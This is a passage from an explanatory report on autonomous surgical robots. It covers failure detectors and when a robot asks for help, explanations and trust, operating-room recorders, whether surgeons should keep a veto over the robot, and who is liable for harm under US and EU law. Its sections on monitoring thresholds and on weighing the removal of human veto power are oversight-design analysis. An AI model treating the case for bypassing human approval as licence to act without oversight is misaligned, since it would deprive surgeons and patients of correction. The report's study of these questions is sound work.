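| Disagreement about position | 2 | 4 |
| Disagreement about rotation | 2 | 8 |
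| Either of these | 1 | 9 |

Using either trigger catches one more failure than using position alone, but adds five needless requests. That is worthwhile if a missed failure does more than five times as much harm as a needless request, as it often would in surgery.

The trade-off between missed failures and needless requests changes when failures are rare. If 20 of 1,000 actions would fail and the error rates stayed the same, the position trigger would miss about 2 failures and make 206 needless requests, while the combined trigger would miss about 1 and make 464. Catching one more failure would require about 258 more needless requests, and only one in 25 of the combined trigger's requests would be genuine. A surgeon might well start dismissing them.

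The paper reports that its method raised the success rate from 47.5% to 95%, but a person completed all the added successes. The gain shows that the robot often asked for help at the right time, but isn't evidence that it became better at handling tissue. The thresholds also didn't always work well on new tasks. In ten trials of a two-handed task, the position trigger produced seven requests when only one was necessary, though the rotation trigger produced exactly one.

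Disagreement between copies of a policy can also appear late. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a needle-insertion policy in a simulator. When the robot dropped the needle at step 8, the detector flagged it only at step 30, perhaps because the gripper or the tissue mostly hid the needle from the camera. The system is designed to return control to the surgeon when the detector flags a problem, but the tests let the policy continue, so they did not test the handover.

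The copies of the policy may also disagree because there is more than one good route. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the copies may split between the two. Empleo and colleagues recognise this problem. In their design, it could be worse than a false alarm, because the robot follows the mean of the copies' proposals, which might lead straight into the obstacle.

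Misreading agreement among the copies is more dangerous than misreading disagreement, because copies that learned from the same recordings can share a mistake. In the hypothetical gallbladder case, all five might agree on the wrong duct.

### Setting an alarm from successful runs

A failure detector can compare what the camera shows with what it normally shows after the same movements. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained such a detector only on successful demonstrations. It takes a short sequence of images and the robot's commands, and scores how unusual the next image is.

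The alarm threshold was the highest score recorded across 19 successful runs of the policy. If the next successful run is of the same kind, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of the highest scores from all 20 runs, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm. This method, called conformal calibration, needs no examples of failure. But it limits only false alarms, not missed failures, and the limit no longer holds if the patient or camera setup differs from those in the 19 runs.

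The researchers tested the detector on four tasks. In simulation, the robot picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post. On a real da Vinci research robot, it pulled back synthetic tissue and inserted a small tube. They scored 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones:

| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| New detector, camera on the robot's wrist | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| New detector, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |
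| Disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |

The last row reports results for the method from the chicken and cow tissue experiment after it was adapted to a different kind of policy, so it isn't a direct test of the original. The second row is probably the better guide to current hospital robots, which usually rely on an endoscope and have no wrist cameras. Even with the wrist camera, the detector caught 98.7% of the failures the researchers staged but only 87.8% of those the policy produced by itself.

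The wrist-camera alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began. It took 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the camera, but 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar place. In the drilling experiment, people took 1.15 seconds to respond to a tone. Adding that to the average alarm delay gives about 2.1 seconds, during which an instrument moving at 10 millimetres a second would travel about 21 millimetres. If the alarm put the robot into a safe state before calling the surgeon, the instrument would travel about 10 millimetres plus its stopping distance.

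When the robot asks for help, it should also tell the surgeon what they are taking over. A high score could mean a dropped needle or a dirty lens, which need different responses. Cho and colleagues report that the surgeon who worked with the humanoid wanted a warning before any fault and "an elegant way to abort". The surgeon also pointed out that they could not go on operating if the robot had to withdraw the endoscope, so for a robot that holds the camera, asking for help early matters more than withdrawing quickly.

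### Do explanations improve judgement or only trust?

The most relevant experiment concerns registration, the matching of X-rays taken during surgery to a three-dimensional scan. A poor match can send a drill or an implant to the wrong place. In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) asked five engineers to accept or reject matches, with 12 tasks in each condition. The AI's explanation included a heat map of the image areas that had influenced its verdict and showed whether the verdict was certain.

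| Who judged the match | Correct |
|---|---|
| Engineers alone | 54.7% |
| Engineers with the AI's verdict | about 71% |
| Engineers with the verdict and explanation | 68.1% |
| AI alone | 76% |

The researchers weighted the engineers' scores to reflect how often the AI is right in practice. Explanations raised the engineers' trust but not their overall accuracy, which fell from 71% to 68.1%. That drop means little with only five participants, and none of them was a surgeon. The more worrying result is that, with or without explanations, the engineers did slightly worse than if they had accepted every AI verdict, which would have scored 76%.

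Research on medical imaging is more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations increased trust in 24 of 33 assessments and improved decisions in 23 of 34 studies. Some of the improvement may come from the AI's advice rather than the explanations. For example, one cited gain, from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis, came from AI assistance that included an explanation, so it doesn't isolate the explanation's effect.

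A surgeon most needs an explanation when the AI is wrong. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), heat maps did little to help doctors on cases the AI got wrong. Accuracy was low and about the same whether doctors saw the AI's answer alone, a heat map, another aid or no AI. These cases may simply have been harder.

The labels that improved incision lines in stomach surgery gave surgeons a claim about the patient that they could check against the tissue in front of them. A heat map describes the program, and a surgeon may have no way to tell a good one from a bad one. A label such as "This is the cystic duct, and here is where it joins the gallbladder" is therefore likely to be more useful during an operation than a heat map.

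Heat maps and similar tools may be more valuable before surgery, when engineers and hospitals have time to work out how a system fails and when it should not be used. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) argues that this understanding requires explainability. *Unveiling the Algorithm* adds that a transparent program can still be badly validated, and that a thoroughly tested one may be worth relying on even if its explanations are coarse.

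### Why a stated plan may not reveal the cause of a movement

SRT-H's low-level policy receives both the camera images and the written instruction. During training, an instruction to clip a tube would normally accompany an image of a tube ready for clipping, so the policy could learn to act mainly on the image and give the instruction little weight. The screen would still display a sensible plan, and the robot's movements would match it on ordinary patients, but they might not match it on an unusual patient.

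Engineers can test whether an instruction controls a robot's movement by changing the instruction while keeping the picture the same. If the movement doesn't change, the instruction isn't controlling it. SRT-H's corrective instructions evidently have some influence, but its videos don't show how much each movement depends on them.

An explanation produced after a decision can be even further from what caused the decision. *Unveiling the Algorithm* distinguishes a model's inner logic from the reasons that a separate analysis supplies later. For example, if a program recognised wolves by the snow around them, a later explanation could cite the animal's ears and muzzle. It could describe them accurately and still be wrong about how the program recognised the wolf.

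Cable-driven surgical instruments may also deviate from the policy's commands, as Huang and colleagues point out. A preview based on the commands would then show the intended path, which would differ slightly from the actual one.

### Recording who decided what

Some hospitals already record operations with systems similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. *The OR black box in urology* describes systems that capture synchronised video, sound and physiological data, and cites first-year results showing a median of 20 errors per operation. Few of those errors would reach a database of adverse events. *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room* argues that a culture of secrecy limits what hospitals learn from such events. But the evidence on recorders is narrow. *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency* found 17 studies, all of one product and almost all from the United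 States and Canada.

Robots keep their own data. For *Validation of expected objective performance indicators in surgical data analysis*, researchers collected the position and orientation of the da Vinci's arms in 1,016 operations, along with each use of the clutch and of electrical energy. That goes a long way in teleoperation, but once software can also move the instrument, a reviewer needs to know where each command came from. The record should include:

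- the images and sensor readings that the software received, with its version, limits and alarm thresholds
- the plan, labels and warnings that were on the surgeon's screen
- every command, marked as coming from the surgeon, the policy or a safety limit, and the movement that followed
- every approval, refusal and override, with spoken commands both as the surgeon said them and as the software recognised them.

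All of this has to share one clock. Consider a hypothetical four seconds of a gallbladder removal:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The screen shows a proposed clip, with uncertainty below the alarm threshold |
| 1.4 s | The surgeon approves it |
| 2.6 s | The surgeon says "wait" |
| 2.9 s | The clip begins to close |
| 3.1 s | The software recognises "wait" |
| 3.4 s | The arm stops with the clip closed |

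The surgeon approved the clip but withdrew approval before the clip began to close, and the robot acted during the half-second that speech recognition took. If the sound recording ran half a second late, "wait" would appear at 3.1 seconds, and a reviewer would wrongly conclude that the surgeon had objected too late. Even a perfect record can show only what information the surgeon had and how long they had to consider it, not what they understood at 1.4 seconds.

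Full recordings are long, so reviewers will want summaries. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* describes EndoDigest, which condenses a video by recognising the stages of an operation and locating key events. Hospitals should also keep the full recording, because a summary could leave out a moment that later proves important.

Recorders also fail. In *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery*, the motion logs for one stage of prostate removal were complete in only 98 of 132 operations, mainly because of network problems soon after the hospital adopted the robot. A robot that acts by itself should store its record locally first and shouldn't start an autonomous step while the recorder isn't working.

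## Should a surgeon ever give up the power to intervene?

A full record of overrides might show that surgeons were usually wrong to stop the robot. Their power to intervene would then be hurting patients, and the hospital would have to decide whether surgeons should keep it.

A hospital could weaken the surgeon's power to intervene or remove it. Letting the robot proceed unless the surgeon vetoes its action takes less time than requiring approval. Removing the veto as well would leave nobody able to correct the robot's mistakes, but it would also prevent people from interrupting the robot when it is right.

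### The argument from patient benefit

Surgeons have a duty to do what is best for the patient, and the usual reason for keeping a person in control of a robot is to protect the patient. If a robot acts better or faster than the surgeon can judge, requiring the surgeon's approval makes the outcome worse and harms the patients the rule is meant to protect. This argument applies even to an imperfect robot, as long as it does better alone than with a surgeon who can overrule it.

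There is some evidence that human oversight can make results worse. Five engineers who checked X-ray matches with an AI's help did slightly worse than the AI would have done alone, although none of them was a surgeon.

Speed matters most when the body moves faster than a person can respond. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* gives the example of autonomous ablation inside a beating heart, where the clinician would have to rely entirely on the robot to burn a continuous line of tissue. The clinician might still be able to stop the burn, but couldn't usefully approve each of the robot's movements.

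A delay of minutes can also harm a patient. In a stroke caused by a large clot, specialists can thread a catheter up to the brain and pull the clot out, a procedure called thrombectomy. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, says that every ten minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability, that half of Americans are more than an hour from an advanced centre, and that only about 12% of the people who need a thrombectomy get one. In 2026 it committed up to $175.3 million over five years to a programme that includes four teams building robots for the procedure. By the end, the teams must demonstrate fully autonomous interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers.

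If each minute of delay adds about the same amount of disability, an hour's journey adds about 234 days, whereas a surgeon who takes ten seconds to approve a step adds about 16 hours. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having a robot nearby, and a distant specialist could supervise that robot while preserving most of that benefit. The extra 16 hours of disability matter, but a catheter that tears an artery in the brain can kill the patient. ARPA-H's stated aim, entire interventions "without direct human input", leaves room for a doctor who holds a veto and seldom uses it.

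### Restricted unconditional autonomy

Ficuciello and colleagues discuss the argument as a more speculative question near the end of their 2019 article. They begin with a mild version, in which a robot that can plan and act faster than a person would start its chosen strategy by default. The surgeon could only veto the strategy, and would have very little time to do so.

Their stronger version leaves the surgeon with no power to permit or block the action. They call it restricted unconditional autonomy and place it between levels 3 and 4. It is restricted to a narrow task, well short of a whole operation, and unconditional because the robot chooses a strategy and carries it out without anyone's approval. They suggest it for severe bleeding from an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery that can burst. The first task is to stabilise the patient from inside the blood vessels, which a robot might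 do sooner than a surgeon could. No robot had such autonomy when they wrote, but they considered it less remote than levels 4 and 5.

The example is more convincing if the aneurysm bursts during treatment, when the robot's catheter is already beside it and a delay of a few seconds may matter. If the patient arrives by ambulance already bleeding, the team still has to take scans and thread a catheter into the artery, so waiting a few seconds for approval makes little difference.

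The answer also depends on what the robot does next. If it inflated a small balloon to block the artery, the surgeon could look at the picture a moment later and deflate the balloon if there was no bleed. Packing the aneurysm with metal coils would be much harder to undo. The proposal is therefore most defensible for temporary actions that give the surgeon time to make the next decision. Ficuciello and colleagues don't say whether the surgeon could still halt the robot midway. Keeping that power wouldn't delay treatment, though a surgeon could still use it wrongly.

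### When does a veto do more good than harm?

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. A veto lowers expected harm when

**p × d × H > (1 − p) × f × h**

The left side is the harm the surgeon prevents. The robot errs in a share p of operations, the surgeon corrects a share d of those errors, and each correction prevents harm H. The right side is the harm the surgeon causes. When the robot is right, the surgeon mistakenly overrides it at a rate f, and each mistaken override does harm h.

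The numbers in this table are invented. H is 10 and h is 1, so one corrected error makes up for ten mistaken overrides.

| Invented case | p | d | f | Harm prevented in 10,000 operations | Harm caused in 10,000 operations | Effect of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable robot | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 500 | 198 | Helps |
| More reliable robot | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 50 | 200 | Hurts |
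| Less reliable robot, very short time to object | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 100 | 198 | Hurts |
| Less reliable robot, less expert surgeon | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 | 495 | Hurts |

The surgeon is equally good in the first two rows. The more reliable robot makes fewer errors for the surgeon to catch, but the surgeon has about as many chances to interrupt a correct action. For this surgeon, the veto stops helping once the robot errs in fewer than about one operation in 250.

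The third row shows that a brief veto can do more harm than good, even with the less reliable robot, if the surgeon has time to correct only one error in ten but still makes as many mistaken overrides. A shorter window might also reduce the mistaken overrides, so a brief veto could still be worthwhile.

Requiring approval also makes every patient wait, including those for whom the robot was right. In the first row, the veto prevents a net 302 units of harm in 10,000 operations, or about 0.03 per patient. If waiting for approval did more harm than that to the average patient without improving the surgeon's judgement, requiring approval would be worse than no supervision.

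No good measurements of d or f exist for surgeons supervising autonomous robots. An assumed d of 0.5 may be too high, since even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when an AI gave them wrong advice.

### The problem of less expert surgeons

Microsurgeons sew together very small blood vessels to reattach severed fingers and rebuild breasts after cancer. Few surgeons can do this, and Ficuciello and colleagues expect demand to grow as populations age and diabetic complications become more common. A robot that sewed the vessels by itself could let many more surgeons offer these operations. But a surgeon who can't sew such a vessel may also be unable to tell when the robot is sewing it badly.

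In the last row of the table, which shows a possible outcome, the less expert surgeon corrects one error in ten and interrupts one correct action in 20, so patients would be better off if that surgeon had no veto. This is a poor reason to remove the veto, because the robot still errs in one operation in 100 and nobody competent is supervising it. Allowing only expert microsurgeons to use the robot would restore proper supervision but lose most of the benefit.

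Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether training could prepare less experienced surgeons to supervise a robot, and leave the question open. One promising approach is to train them to judge the robot's results more than its movements. A surgeon who couldn't have placed the stitches can still check whether the joined vessel leaks and whether blood flows through it. The check comes after the robot has acted, so it works only for errors that somebody can still repair.

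The answer also depends on what the patient would get without the robot. Ficuciello and colleagues describe transanal endoscopic microsurgery, in which surgeons remove rectal tumours through the anus. Even trained surgeons often prefer to leave the wound in the bowel wall open, because closing it in such a narrow space is the hardest part. A small but significant share of patients then develop abscesses in the pelvis. If a robot tried to close the wound and failed without doing damage, the surgeon could leave it open, as they might have done anyway. A surgeon who relied on a robot to rejoin the artery in a severed finger would have no such fallback, so the hospital would need an expert within reach.

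### Remote, military and space surgery

Distance weakens a veto much as a short time to object does. *Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery* (2022) lists transmission delay as a significant challenge for controlling robots over long distances, and Liang and colleagues cite earlier research describing delays below 150 milliseconds as desirable in surgery. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, during which an instrument moving at 10 millimetres a second covers 26 millimetres. A surgeon on Earth would correct almost none of the errors that happen this fast, so d would be close to zero for them. If the link failed, the surgeon couldn't intervene at all, and d would be zero for every error.

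The robot therefore needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with the surgeon. Often it can wait in a safe state, but if it is halfway through stopping a bleed, waiting may be the most dangerous choice. Designers could give the surgeon a veto while the link works and let the robot finish a specified task alone if the link fails. This would be restricted unconditional autonomy that begins only when the surgeon is out of reach.

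The *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* records that participants preferred to keep people involved. For remote and battlefield surgery, they expected robots to carry out structured subtasks while distant experts supervised the critical decisions, with different modes for crises and calmer periods. This arrangement requires a working communication link to the experts whenever a critical decision comes up.

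The US military's research agency, DARPA, is planning for a setting with no surgeon. In September 2025 it invited proposals for robots that find and stop bleeding inside the abdomen and pelvis, where nobody can apply a tourniquet. The solicitation, *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH)* (2025), reports that about 24% of battlefield deaths in recent conflicts were potentially survivable, and that bleeding in the torso contributed to 60% of those, or about one battlefield death in seven.

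A medic would position the robot, change its instruments and give it "limited oversight". The software would locate the bleed, decide whether to treat it and choose the treatment. In answers to applicants, DARPA's *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage* (2025) confirms that the medic should make no decisions about steering the robot inside a vessel or about the procedure to stop the bleeding. DARPA also prefers procedures that need little monitoring afterwards.

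The main reason for autonomy here is that no surgeon may be available to approve the intervention, rather than that the system must act quickly. By the end of the three-year programme, the system must find and stop the bleeding within an hour and keep it stopped for 48 hours while the casualty travels to a surgeon. DARPA assumes that the system cannot help anyone who would bleed to death in under 30 minutes. An hour would leave plenty of time for a surgeon's approval, so the argument for bypassing surgeons is much weaker if a link to one is working.

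These robots should therefore be compared with what a medic can do alone, and one that no hospital should accept might still save lives at the front. They are a long way from being tested there. DARPA will evaluate them on large animals in a laboratory, and the programme will end with only a design for a portable version.

Even without a say in the surgery, people would still influence how often the robot operates needlessly, because they choose which casualties to test. DARPA wants at least 95% of the bleeds that the system reports to be real, but this figure depends on how many of the people tested are bleeding. A hypothetical detector might recognise 95% of casualties who are bleeding and correctly clear 95% of those who aren't. If 90% of the people tested are bleeding, more than 99% of its reports are correct. If only 10% are bleeding, 68% are correct, and the rest could lead to unnecessary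 procedures. DARPA assumes that someone has already picked out the casualty as a likely case, and this choice may be the most important control that people keep.

Surgery on a spacecraft presents the same problem with longer delays. A signal to Mars can take 20 minutes each way, so no one on Earth could veto an urgent action in time. The crew would have to decide in advance which emergencies the robot may handle alone, and the crew member supervising it would probably know less about surgery than the less expert surgeon in the table.

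### Rare errors, unusual patients and trust

The calculation depends on accurate inputs, and the most important ones are hard to measure. The gallbladder robot SRT-H, for example, has a record of eight operations. To be 95% confident that a robot errs in fewer than one operation in 250, researchers would need about 750 operations in a row without an error, and for one in 1,000 they would need about 3,000.

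If the robot errs once in 1,000 operations, even 3,000 operations would produce only about three errors, far too few to estimate what share surgeons correct. Vetoes also make errors harder to count, because when a surgeon stops the robot, nobody finds out for certain whether it was about to make a mistake.

A robot with a low average error rate can also be dangerous for some patients. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of patients have unusual anatomy and that the robot errs in 4% of their operations, compared with 0.02% of everyone else's. Its average error rate is still about 0.1%, at which the veto appears to do more harm than good. But with the surgeon from the first two rows, the veto prevents about ten times as much harm as it causes among the unusual patients, while causing about 20 times as much as it prevents among the others. The best rule would keep the veto only for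 the unusual patients, which requires someone to recognise them before the robot starts.

Control may also matter for reasons other than results. The American College of Surgeons warned in June 2026 that remote and autonomous surgery could further distance surgeons from patients. It said that poor explanations of complex technology can quickly erode trust after a bad outcome. A surgeon with a veto can at least explain why they did or didn't use it.

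This supports keeping a veto that makes little difference to safety, but it gives much weaker support to one that makes bad outcomes more common. In the second row of the table, the veto adds 150 units of harm in 10,000 operations. If the hospital keeps it only so that somebody in the room can answer for the robot, it harms patients for the sake of accountability. The hospital could instead name a person who authorised the robot to act alone, understood its limits and answers for that decision. Some patients may still prefer a surgeon who can step in, even at a slightly higher risk, and the hospital has time to ask them before a planned operation.

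### What evidence could justify removing a veto?

Implanted defibrillators already act without waiting for human approval. Doctors fit them in patients at risk of a sudden, lethal heart rhythm. The device monitors the heart continuously and delivers a shock within seconds of detecting such a rhythm. There may be no doctor nearby, and the patient may already be unconscious.

Several things make it acceptable for an implanted defibrillator to act without a doctor's approval. Waiting for approval would often be fatal. The device reads a simple electrical signal and has only a few possible responses, and a doctor sets the heart rates that trigger them. Doctors can test the device by starting a dangerous rhythm under controlled conditions and checking that it ends the rhythm. A needless shock is painful and can cause harm, but patients usually survive it, whereas a missed rhythm can kill. The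 device also stores the heart's signal from each episode, so a doctor can check whether the shock was justified and adjust the settings.

People have kept some power over it even so. With most models, holding a magnet over the device suspends the shocks.

A robot treating a burst aneurysm would have to recognise bleeding in a moving image and steer through arteries that differ between patients. It could be wrong in many more ways than a defibrillator, and nobody could test it by making a patient bleed. The robot that only inflates a balloon comes closest to the defibrillator, because its task is narrow and a doctor can soon undo a mistake.

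As a compromise, a medic or a less expert surgeon could have a veto limited to dangers they can recognise. Many public defibrillators already give bystanders this kind of veto. They analyse the heart rhythm and then prompt a bystander to press a button to deliver the shock. Like Article 36's person with the fire button, the bystander usually can't judge whether the machine's analysis is right, but they can see whether somebody is touching the patient, which the machine can't detect.

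Before a hospital removes the surgeon's veto, it should see a comparison of the same robot with and without that veto. Researchers could run the comparison in a simulator, with planted errors that occur often enough to measure. The override button would work normally in half the trials, while in the rest it would record the surgeon's decision but let the robot continue, to show whether each override would have helped. The cases should include unusual anatomy, and the robot should require approval whenever a patient falls outside the group it was tested on.

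Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that comparing robots with surgeons might one day justify restricted unconditional autonomy. They also note that robots may learn to do things no surgeon can, which would have no human benchmark. Researchers could still compare how the robot performs with and without a surgeon's veto.

The calculation also depends on how much worse a missed bleed is than a needless balloon, which evidence can't settle. Patients should have a say in that judgement, and there is a precedent for including them. UCLH (2024), a London hospital trust, led a consensus framework with University College London for introducing increasingly autonomous surgical robots, and it took account of the views of patients as well as those of clinicians, hospitals and developers.

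The easiest veto to give up is one the surgeon could never use in time. Removing it makes no difference to the patient and prevents anyone from later blaming the surgeon for not pressing a button that couldn't have helped.

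## Who answers for harm, and what do law and consent require?

When a robot injures a patient, the party that has to pay may not be the one to blame. Blame depends on what someone knew and could have done. The law can make a manufacturer pay for an injury that was nobody's fault, or a hospital pay for an employee's mistake.

### When is the surgeon to blame?

Ficuciello and colleagues hold that a surgeon who neglects to supervise a robot is responsible only for harm that better supervision might have prevented. Suppose a surgeon reads messages while a robot works. In one operation, the robot's stitches drift apart over five minutes and the bowel later leaks. In another, the robot closes a clip on the wrong duct in a third of a second. The surgeon neglected the same duty both times, but watching would have prevented only the first injury. In the second case, the surgeon is to blame for carelessness,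 but reading messages does not make them responsible for the injury. Under the tracing condition, an earlier decision could still make them responsible for it, such as starting the robot before anyone had identified the duct.

A surgeon could deserve some blame for a harm that attention might have prevented and still win an ordinary negligence case. In such a case, an American or English court asks whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If attentive surgeons catch three in ten errors of a certain kind, attention probably wouldn't have prevented the harm.

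If the surgeon fulfilled every duty, another party is to blame only if it failed in a duty of its own. For example, the hospital may have assigned the surgeon a robot after half a day's training, or the manufacturer may have known that the software misread inflamed tissue without disclosing it.

### Can there be nobody to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He started from the ordinary view that people are responsible for a machine only if they know enough about it and control it enough to determine what it does. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they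 do.

Robert Sparrow argued for a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) by ruling out each candidate for responsibility. The programmers don't control the weapon's choices and may have warned that it could choose a wrong target. The commander who sends it out doesn't choose the target either. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

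The argument is weaker for surgery than for war. A policy that stops learning before it reaches the hospital differs somewhat from the machines Matthias describes, because engineers can test the same version that will operate on patients. Even if they cannot predict a particular movement, they may know that the policy fails on one inflamed gallbladder in 20. Someone who deploys it knowing that failure rate has taken a risk on the patient's behalf and can answer for that decision.

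Surgery already causes some harm for which no one is to blame. A join that a competent surgeon has made well sometimes leaks, and few people think this makes surgery immoral. A gap in responsibility that people created by choice would be new, for instance if they let a robot act alone without deciding who answers for it. Naming someone beforehand would close much of that gap, and the law can ensure that the patient receives compensation even if no one deserves blame.

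### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they barely controlled. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They stalled the plane and 228 people died. The pilots made mistakes, but years of automation had left them with little practice in that kind of flying, and the system handed over control when it was hardest to use.

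A surgeon supervising a robot could easily be held liable for the robot's error. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* that when a robot breaks down, attention turns to the manufacturer, but when a patient is injured and nobody reports a breakdown, liability shifts almost automatically to the surgeon. If a learned policy clips the wrong duct without malfunctioning, the log will record a working machine and the surgeon's approval.

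An approval button can therefore protect the manufacturer better than it protects the patient, because it creates evidence of a human decision even when the surgeon had one second to respond and no way to judge the robot's proposal. A surgeon is a moral crumple zone only when held responsible for more than they were able to control. A surgeon who skipped the training and ignored a clear warning is not one, because they had real control and failed to use it.

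### Surgeon, hospital and manufacturer in court

Existing law divides liability fairly clearly among surgeons, hospitals and manufacturers. A surgeon is liable for negligence, which means falling below the standard of a competent colleague. A hospital can be liable for its employees' mistakes and for its own, such as poor maintenance or letting an untrained surgeon use the robot. A manufacturer is liable for a defect in the product's design, construction or warnings.

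Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues argue that autonomy makes responsibility for harm harder to assign. The robot may perform the harmful action after the surgeon has selected the task, or the surgeon may perform it along a route the robot proposed. In either case, the injury results from the combination of their actions, and each party can blame the other.

Two well-known cases show what courts have decided. In 2008, a urologist in Washington State used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. It was the surgeon's first such operation without an experienced colleague overseeing him. Intuitive Surgical, the robot's maker, had advised new users not to start with obese patients or those with previous lower abdominal surgery, and Taylor was in both groups. He suffered severe complications and died four years later.

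In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington's Supreme Court held that Intuitive, the robot's manufacturer, had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon, because the hospital had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. The court overturned a jury verdict for Intuitive because the trial judge had told the jury to consider whether the company had warned the surgeon, but not whether it had warned the hospital.

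The da Vinci only copied the surgeon's movements, so the court didn't have to consider autonomy, and its ruling binds only Washington's courts. But the court's reasoning matters more for autonomous robots. If a robot's control policy can't handle inflamed tissue, the hospital needs to know that before it decides who may supervise the robot and which patients are suitable.

The German case concerned ROBODOC, which milled bone by itself. A patient had a hip replacement with it in 1995, suffered nerve damage and sued. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2006 that using a new method was not negligent in itself. It also ruled that doctors who choose a method whose risks are not yet fully understood must tell the patient that unknown risks can't be ruled out.

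The patient still lost, because the injury was nerve damage, a known risk of hip replacement that the doctors had mentioned. A patient might have had a stronger claim for an injury that nobody had warned of, such as the muscle damage that a later trial found after ROBODOC operations.

Both judgments depended on who had told what to whom, not on whether the robot had made a bad decision. Warnings and disclosure will probably remain central to claims about learned policies too, because a patient can prove what a leaflet left out much more easily than why a neural network moved the robot's arm.

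Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose settling more of this before anyone is hurt. They suggest "Robo-Terms", modelled on Incoterms, the standard clauses that international traders use to decide who bears which risk during shipping. A hospital and a manufacturer could use them to agree on who maintains the robot, trains the staff and checks the patient's position. They also propose a Robot Impact Assessment, in which the parties list the risks of a particular procedure and name someone to deal with each. Settling these matters early is sensible, provided the weaker party can negotiate. Otherwise, a large manufacturer could use standard terms to push the risk onto hospitals, and hospitals could push it onto surgeons.

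### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Under European product liability law, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. The revised directive replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly covers software, including AI. It also extends liability beyond the sale, for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A company that can update a robot's software may be liable if it fails to fix a known safety problem.

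The hardest part for a patient is proving that there was a defect. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, describe three presumptions that help. Applied to the hypothetical robot that clipped the wrong duct, they would work roughly as follows:

| What the court may presume | When | Would it help this patient? |
|---|---|---|
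| The product was defective | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | Probably not, because the arm moved smoothly to the wrong place |
| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Yes, but only after the patient has established a defect |
| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, even after disclosure, and the patient shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Yes, this suits a learned policy best |

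The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, perhaps by showing that the policy performed as safely as people could expect and that the surgeon ignored a clear limit on its use.

Under the directive, if a defect and a surgeon's mistake together cause an injury, the mistake also doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. The manufacturer may later claim part of the money from the surgeon or hospital separately. The rule protects the patient's compensation, but the surgeon can still become the crumple zone and take the blame.

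Courts can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence. In Germany, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), they can also order disclosure from companies and authorities outside the lawsuit, such as a software supplier. A defendant who disobeys faces a presumption that the product was defective. That presumption doesn't apply when a third party disobeys, and third parties may refuse to reveal trade secrets. A robot's manufacturer therefore has good reason to keep complete logs, but information may be harder to get from the firm that trained the robot's policy.

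A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for learned policies, but a manufacturer shouldn't be able to rely on it just because nobody can explain a neural network. If tests on unusual anatomy would have exposed the failure, someone could have discovered it without understanding the network. Member states may drop the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Germany is keeping it, while Finland continues to do without it.

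The deadline for putting the directive into national law is 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, so at least four of the 27 countries legislated in time. The directive doesn't apply directly, so patients in a late country must rely on the old rules until its parliament acts.

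The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December. A robot that a hospital bought in 2024 stays under the old rules. Under the directive's preamble, however, a product that is substantially modified by a software update or continued learning counts as newly marketed. An update that let an old robot cut by itself could therefore bring it under the new law.

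Each country's own law still determines when a surgeon or hospital was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### How the United States regulates surgical robots

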